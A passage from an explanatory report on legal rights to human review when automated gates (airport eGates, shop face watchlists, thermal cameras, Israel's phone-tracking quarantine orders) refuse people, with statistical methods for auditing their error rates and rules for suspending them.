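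The member states did not accept the new structure. Their first compromise deleted the rewrite, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception. Under the Council's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, an operator could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. This would partly help a delivery company that wants to suspend couriers automatically. However, the draft keeps the limits on special categories of data, so a suspension based on a failed face match would still need explicit consent or a specific law.

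The package would also make some face checks easier to justify. The June draft allows one-to-one checks if EU or national law provides for them and the person keeps sole control of the biometric data, for example in a template stored on her own phone. Operators should still prefer a method without biometrics where possible. An office could use this exception for a badge that holds the employee's own template, but a shop could not use it for a watchlist, which is not a one-to-one check. According to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the final mandate from October still provides for biometric verification with safeguards.

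These changes are not yet law. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate on 21 October and that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted a position. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, operators in the EU must comply with Article 22 as it stands.

### Britain since February 2026

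Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. For most kinds of data, operators may now make such decisions if they have safeguards. Article 22C requires them to tell the person about the decision and enable her to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

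The change does little for operators whose gates recognise faces or record temperatures, because the permissive regime does not extend to special category data (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Under Article 22B, an operator who wants to automate a significant decision based on such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

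The same reform created a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests". The law firm Wiggin explains that this basis lets organisations process data to prevent or detect crime without first weighing their interests against those of the people concerned. A shop with a watchlist may want to use it, but Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely on it, so a shop that does so needs a person who really decides whether to ban someone.

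The law does not specify what "meaningful" involvement requires, but Article 22D lets ministers do so in regulations. The ICO opened a consultation on its own guidance on 31 March 2026. Refused people gained a more practical tool on 19 June, when a statutory procedure for data protection complaints began, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. An organisation must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and look into it without undue delay.

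### Whether the gate counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. One high-risk use is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The Act exempts one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity. The high-risk class therefore includes a shop's watchlist camera but not Hanneke's passport lane. It also includes border systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents.

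Some systems are hard to classify under the Act. If a gym's camera compares each member's face with the whole membership list, the search is one-to-many, but the owner could argue that the identification is not remote because members take an active part by looking into the camera. A delivery company's selfie check is one-to-one, but could still be high-risk as an employment system if the company uses it to decide whose contract to end. AI that assesses travellers' health risk for a border authority is on the high-risk list. A thermal camera at an office door usually is not, and it may not be AI under the Act's definition if it only compares a reading with a cut-off.

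Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interpret their output, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. For remote identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt police, migration, asylum and border authorities from the two-person check on the ground that it is disproportionate. So a supermarket guard will need a colleague to confirm a match before he approaches a customer, while a border officer may be able to act alone on a watchlist match.

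The two-person rule would not have helped Byron Long, because the entry his face matched was false. The Act does not settle whether a shop may run a watchlist. Its ban on live face recognition in public places applies to police use, with exceptions, and shops still have to comply with the GDPR. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over cameras that scanned every customer to find people whom courts had barred from its shops.

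Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of a decision for which an operator relied on a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. It sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision. It does not apply to the passport lane, because one-to-one checks are not high-risk.

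Most of these duties do not apply yet. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it moved the start of most high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to stand-alone systems in biometrics, employment, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then generally need to comply only after a significant change in their design. A shop that buys an established product in 2027 may therefore avoid the two-person rule for years.

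It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The postponement covers the chapter with the high-risk obligations, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter. A cautious operator would prepare explanations now, since the GDPR may require them anyway.

### The United States and Canada

US law contains no general right to have a person review an automated decision. Illinois has the best-known biometric law, which requires private companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face and lets people sue for damages. Under it, a shopper could sue a shop for scanning her face without consent, even if it recognised her correctly, but not merely for mistaking her for somebody else.

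Colorado's new law comes closer to a right of review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. A guard's signature alone would not exempt a gate from this rule, as it might under a law limited to "solely" automated decisions. After an adverse outcome, people have rights to an explanation, correction of their data and meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The explanation is due within 30 days, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

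The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. It may help people when a system refuses them a job or a public service. It is unlikely to help people refused entry to a shop, because the broader 2024 law did not list shop entry among its consequential decisions. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must also follow from January 2027, similarly focus on matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

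A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not define "timely", agencies can waive the safeguards, and individuals cannot enforce the memorandum in court. A traveller at a federal checkpoint therefore depends mostly on the agency's own procedures, such as the manual check that the TSA promises.

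Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not companies. Before a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, it must complete an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. The levels make a department settle the role of its staff before the system starts. But each department assesses its own system, so it can underestimate the harm of a wrong refusal and end up with lighter duties.

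### Three gates compared

The table applies the EU and British rules in force in December 2026.

| Gate | Who can demand human review | From whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport eGate | Any traveller whom the gate does not let through | The border officer on duty | During the same crossing, but with no maximum wait |
| Shop watchlist | A shopper, if the system in effect decided alone and the ban affects her significantly | The shop, and the list company if it shares responsibility for the data | Usually within one month |
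| Workplace thermal camera | An employee or visitor, if the system processed their data and in effect decided alone | The employer or building operator | Usually within one month |

Travellers are in the strongest position because border law lets only officers refuse entry. The Schengen Borders Code also requires border guards to supervise automated gates used by visitors registered in the Entry/Exit System. None of these rules sets how many officers must be on duty.

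A shopper whose refusal falls outside Article 22 can still ask for her data and have errors corrected. The GDPR gives the operator one month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. If the shop and the list company are jointly responsible, she may approach either, and neither can properly send her to the other. She may learn little if she relies on the regulator instead. The ICO's letter about Facewatch, for example, is partly blacked out.

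The law is least certain for thermal cameras. If a guard reads a temperature from a screen and nobody stores it, data protection law may not apply, and a worker who is sent home has to rely on employment law. If the camera system does process personal data, the readings are health data. Few employers could then let the camera decide alone, because workers are seldom free to refuse consent. In the United States, a temperature check counts as a medical examination, which disability law lets employers require of staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Neither legal system entitles the worker to an immediate check with a contact thermometer, which would help most.

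### Whether these rights can work at a door

Legislators designed rights of this kind for slow written decisions such as a refused loan. The GDPR allows the operator a month to answer, but Hanneke has fifty minutes. An ejected shopper is expected to find out which company is responsible and write to it. On this view, a formal right to human review mostly protects the operator, who can cite it even though hardly anyone uses it.

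Much of the law binds the operator before anyone challenges a refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so a shop can break it by letting a camera ban people, even if no customer complains. The AI Act will require oversight to be built into the product, and Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. The GDPR also requires operators to carry out an impact assessment before they scan faces on a large scale. An airport could state in that assessment who may open the barrier, how long a refused traveller may have to wait and how staff performed in a trial. A regulator could then compare those statements with the gate's logs.

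Other EU laws show that legislators can write rules for fast decisions. The 2004 directive on free movement requires a member state to give an EU citizen who lacks the right travel documents every reasonable opportunity to obtain them, or to prove her right to travel in another way, before turning her back. The newer directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is more specific. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Pa Edrissa Manjang waited 139 days for Uber to restore his account, but he worked in Britain, where the directive does not apply.

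The reply shows convincingly what operators can do, but it is weaker on whether they will do it. Impact assessments are seldom public, no general law sets a waiting time in minutes, and a regulator who never visits the gate cannot tell whether anyone was at the desk. China's rule that an alternative to face recognition must be fast is similarly hard to enforce. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce. The law could require a shop or an office to admit a person if nobody reviews the refusal within ten minutes, since one wrong admission there usually does little harm. A border authority could not accept that rule, but the law could require it to pay travellers a fixed amount for every flight they miss because a desk was unstaffed.

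## Measuring whether challenges work

Regulators assessing whether people can really challenge a gate's refusals usually start with the operator's complaint figures, which can leave out most of the gate's errors. Suppose a gate refuses 1,000 people in a month, 100 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused complains, and one in fifty of the other 900, the operator receives 10 + 18 = 28 complaints. A perfect reviewer upholds 10 of them, a reversal rate of 36 per cent. The operator can then report 10 known errors in 1,000 refusals, or 1 per cent, although 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong.

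The gate in the table makes the same 100 errors in every row, so the apparent rate depends mostly on how easy it is to complain.

| Way to complain | Wrongly refused who complain | Others who complain | Reversal rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form and proof of identity | 2 of 100 | 4 of 900 | 33% | 0.2% |
| Email address on a poster | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 36% | 1% |
| Button at the gate | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 6% |

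An operator that replaces the challenge button with the long form appears to have cut its errors by a factor of thirty. The reversal rate barely changes, because the form deters people who were wrongly refused and people who were correctly refused almost equally.

### Quarantine orders in Israel

Israel's phone tracking during the pandemic shows how hard it is to infer errors from appeals. In March 2020 the government told the General Security Service (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence agency, to find people who had been near COVID-19 patients. Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021) describes the procedure. The Health Ministry sent the agency each patient's name, ID number and contact details. The agency searched two weeks of data for phones that had been within two metres of the patient's for more than 15 minutes. The owners received an order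 to stay at home for 14 days, which barred them from every workplace, shop and school.

The system measured the distance between phones to judge whether people had been exposed. Privacy International's *Israel* points out that phone location does not show whether two people shared a room or stood on either side of a door during a food delivery. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane 2021) cites complaints from people who had only spoken to a patient on the phone. One person who sued over a quarantine order lived in London, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020).

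The first orders came with no right of appeal. Temporary rules later gave the ministry three days just to forward a request for review to the agency, as the Israel Democracy Institute explains. Under a law of July 2020, the ministry could ask the agency to re-examine its data and had to notify the appellant within 24 hours. Appellants had to stay isolated until the decision, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021).

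Many people could not get through to appeal, and callers who gave up did not count as appellants. In early July 2020, more than 30,000 people received quarantine orders in one weekend. Shindman writes in *Israel's corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine* that the ministry's phone system crashed when thousands called to ask how they had been exposed. Israel National News reports that an army call centre later answered a smaller share of calls because it had to train new soldiers.

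The State Comptroller, Israel's audit office, reports in *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* that the ministry accepted about 62 per cent of the objections it received between 1 July and 26 August 2020, rejected about 13 per cent and closed the rest for various reasons. These figures cover all quarantine orders, including those based on interviews with patients. For orders based on phone tracking, Cahane gives an acceptance rate of more than 63 per cent.

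The audit summary does not give the number of objections. Israel National News reports that nearly 50,000 people left quarantine early after appealing. If the ministry accepted 62 per cent of appeals throughout, about 80,000 people appealed, though the two figures may cover different periods.

Estimates of how many people the system wrongly sent home differ far more:

- A ministry representative told a parliamentary committee that there were more than 12,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*.
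- Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute estimated at least 100,000 from official data.
- At a Supreme Court hearing in January 2021, Justice Isaac Amit spoke of almost 400,000, according to All Israel News' *Abuse of power?*. At three days each to get released, Amit said, that meant 1.2 million lost workdays.

By early January the ministry had counted 950,000 people quarantined through tracking since July. Amit's figure implies that about 42 per cent of those orders were wrong, while the ministry's implies 1.3 per cent. Amit's figure was a remark from the bench, not a finding, and the ministry's probably came from an earlier stage of the programme. Nobody published a random check that could have shown the actual error rate.

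### What the auditor and the judges concluded

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* judges the tracking mainly by the share of flagged contacts who later tested positive. That share was about 3.5 per cent, against 24 per cent for contacts whom patients named in interviews. The agency later reported 4.6 per cent, and the ministry 7.3 per cent after leaving out family members and duplicates. The share is a predictive value for infection, so it does not mean that 96.5 per cent of the isolation orders were mistakes, since an order was correct if the person had sat beside a patient for an hour and stayed healthy.

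Some of the same audit's findings favour the programme. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) reports that the agency located 394,701 people and the interviewers 132,762. Almost 30 per cent of all confirmed patients were among the contacts the agency flagged. Rubin and Brodkey (2021), in *A Cure Worse than the Disease?*, mistake the 3.5 per cent for this share.

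The Comptroller told the ministry to find out why so many objections were justified, and told the agency to use appeals to find out whether its location tools were at fault.

On 1 March 2021, six of the seven Supreme Court judges ruled that the government could no longer authorise the tracking without limit, according to Israel's mission in Geneva's *The legality of using surveillance technology*. The Court let the law stand but found the government's use of it unreasonable and disproportionate. From 14 March the agency could track contacts only when a patient did not cooperate with human tracers, whom the Court considered more effective, Michigan Public (2021) reports. Several judges stressed the mistaken messages. Verfassungsblog reports that about 40 per cent of the messages proved unjustified, but does not specify whether that is a share of all messages or only of those examined.

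### What a high acceptance rate proves

If the ministry reviewed the objections correctly, its acceptances set a minimum for the number of wrong orders. They do not give the error rate, because that depends on how much likelier wrongly quarantined people were to object. Let e be the share of orders that were wrong, r the share of objections accepted, and k how many times likelier a wrongly quarantined person was to object. Then

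e / (1 − e) = r / (k × (1 − r)).

| Wrongly quarantined people were | Share of orders that were wrong, if 62% of objections were justified |
|---|---|
| As likely to object as others | 62% |
| 5 times as likely | 25% |
| 20 times as likely | 8% |

In the example at the start of this section k was 5, but nobody measured it in Israel. The same caution applies to the statistic that 98 per cent of DHS TRIP applicants have no connection with the US terrorist watchlist, since people on the list may be less inclined to apply.

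Reviewers can also raise the overturn rate by being lenient. An operator with a long queue and no way to check where a caller was on Tuesday may accept the caller's story. A low rate can mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers repeat its answers, as Uber's support staff did with Manjang. Israel's ombudsman found 43 per cent of the complaints it could investigate in 2023 justified or already put right, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Annual Report Summary 2023*. Those complaints concerned public bodies of every kind, so a high share of justified complaints is not unique to faulty tracking.

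As with the fever cameras, appeals miss everyone the system wrongly clears. The State Comptroller of Israel (2021) reports that, up to 27 January 2021, tracking and interviews together had flagged 48 per cent of 598,207 confirmed cases before they were confirmed.

Individual appeals are still useful as clues, because a count of accepted appeals can make deliberate abuse look like ordinary error. A ministry contractor allegedly sent a former girlfriend into quarantine four times with false messages, and the ministry became suspicious only because she kept appealing.

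### A measurement plan

An operator should log every refusal, including those that an officer reverses within a minute. Otherwise, a passport lane that wrongly refuses 100 genuine travellers a day looks free of errors because officers let them through. Each entry should record the time, gate, software version, cut-off, type of reason and outcome.

Somebody then has to re-check a random sample of the people who did not complain. In the opening example, 972 people did not complain, and 90 of them were wrongly refused. A random 200 would contain about 19 wrong refusals, which scales up to 92 among the 972. Adding the 10 upheld complaints gives an estimate of 102 errors, close to the true 100. With a sample of this size, the estimate could by chance fall anywhere between about 65 and 140, but even the low end is far above the 10 errors that complaints reveal. The reviewer should not know the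 machine's decision, since seeing it shifts people's judgement of faces.

Some refusals leave no evidence to check later. A shop can keep the two pictures and the till footage, but staff can't measure a visitor's Monday temperature on Friday. Staff at a thermal camera therefore have to choose which visitors to sample at the door and take a contact reading there. The Israeli ministry could have phoned a few hundred randomly chosen recipients each week and asked where they had been. The agency did make random quality checks, but the Comptroller's summary gives no error rate from them.

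Test visitors can measure the review as well as the gate. Suppose 20 colleagues who were wrongly refused and 20 who were rightly refused each file a complaint, and reviewers uphold 18 complaints from the first group and 12 from the second. The review corrects nearly all the wrongful refusals, but it also accepts most of the unfounded complaints, so its acceptance rate is a poor measure of the gate's errors. The testers need a new story each time, or staff will learn to recognise them.

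Waiting time should run from the refusal until someone with the power to reverse it makes a decision. The figures must include people who leave before then. If eight travellers wait three minutes each for a decision and two give up after half an hour, the average wait for a decision is three minutes, but a fifth of the travellers never got one. The share of all travellers who get a decision within a fixed limit, here 80 per cent within ten minutes, is less likely to make the service look better than it is.

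Results also need breaking down by group, because some groups complain more readily than others. If a gate wrongly refuses 50 people from each of two groups, ten people from the first group might complain but only one from the second. An operator that upheld all these complaints and judged the gate by them would wrongly conclude that it works ten times better for the second group. Small groups need a larger share of the audit sample than their size alone would give them, or chance will obscure the differences between groups.

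The operator should publish its refusals, overrides, complaints, reversals, unanswered calls and audit estimate together. New Zealand's supermarket trial came closest, publishing counts of scans, alerts and confirmed alerts, while Britain withholds even the referral rates of its eGates. Managers should not make any of these figures a staff target. Indian nutrition workers who had to show high match rates described removing the women who failed to match.

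### When to suspend a gate

Before a gate goes into service, its operator should decide which results will take away the machine's power to refuse, because once the gate is running there will always be a reason to wait for better data. The triggers below are proposals.

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| An audit finds that fewer refusals are right than the operator's own minimum | The gate only logs until a new audit passes |
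| Nobody with authority reaches a refused person within the time limit | A shop admits the person; a border lane closes and travellers go to a staffed desk |
| Two audits in a row find wrongful refusals at least twice as common in one group as in the rest | The gate only logs until the operator has fixed the cause |
| One watchlist entry sets off alerts in places that one person could not have visited | Staff remove the entry until they have checked it |
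| The vendor changes the software without notice | The gate only logs until the operator has tested the cut-off again |

A trigger needs a large enough sample. Suppose 10 per cent of a gate's refusals are wrong, the operator tolerates up to 15 per cent, and auditors check 50 refusals a week. Chance alone would push the result over 15 per cent about one week in eight, and the operator would soon learn to ignore the trigger. With 200 checks a week, this would happen about one week in a hundred.

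None of the documented suspensions followed such a rule. Sainsbury's pause after a wrongful challenge covered one branch, but a pause should cover every gate that shares the suspected cause.

Israel's law limited each authorisation to 21 days, but the government kept renewing them. Verfassungsblog notes that Chief Justice Esther Hayut criticised the lack of clear criteria. An expiry date does little if the people who renew the system never have to show that it met a standard. The audited objections dated from before 27 August 2020, and the Court's restrictions took effect 200 days after that date. Pearl Cohen's *Israeli High Court Orders Govt to Minimize Cellular Network Based Tracking* reports that a parliamentary committee then voted against further use in late March 2021. The government revived the tracking for the Omicron variant in late 2021 and dropped it within days amid widespread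 criticism, according to All Israel News' *Phone tracking by Shin Bet to end tonight*. Judges, legislators and ministers stopped the programme each time.

### Costs and the surveillance objection

Checking 200 refusals at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, so a quarterly audit needs roughly 130 hours a year. That is a small amount of work for an airport. A single shop with five refusals a month could not collect a useful sample, so the chain or the vendor would have to pool results from many branches. Suspension also has a downside, since a shop that switches off its watchlist loses warnings about violent visitors.

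The harder objection to auditing by group is that it requires new personal data. To learn whether a gate wrongly refuses Black women more often, an operator has to know which of the people it refused are Black women, and it may end up with a file of faces labelled by race. Governments do reuse personal data for new purposes. In Israel, the agency had collected phone records for security purposes for nearly two decades before the government used them to order quarantines. The Comptroller also found four incidents in which the agency broke its own rules in ways that could affect privacy.

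An operator can reduce the danger considerably by asking a random sample of refused people to describe themselves on a voluntary form, and giving the answers to an outside auditor who never sees the faces and publishes only totals. It can also delete the individual answers after each audit. People who distrust the operator may decline, which would bias the results, so the auditor should report how many declined.

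Paid volunteers avoid the problem because they agree to give their data for a test. They can supply most of what an audit needs at a passport lane, but not at a watchlist camera, where shop employees choose whom to list and whom to approach. A volunteer's walk past the camera does not test those choices, so the audit also needs some data about the people staff turned away. A shop that finds this data too intrusive to collect should also reconsider scanning every customer's face.
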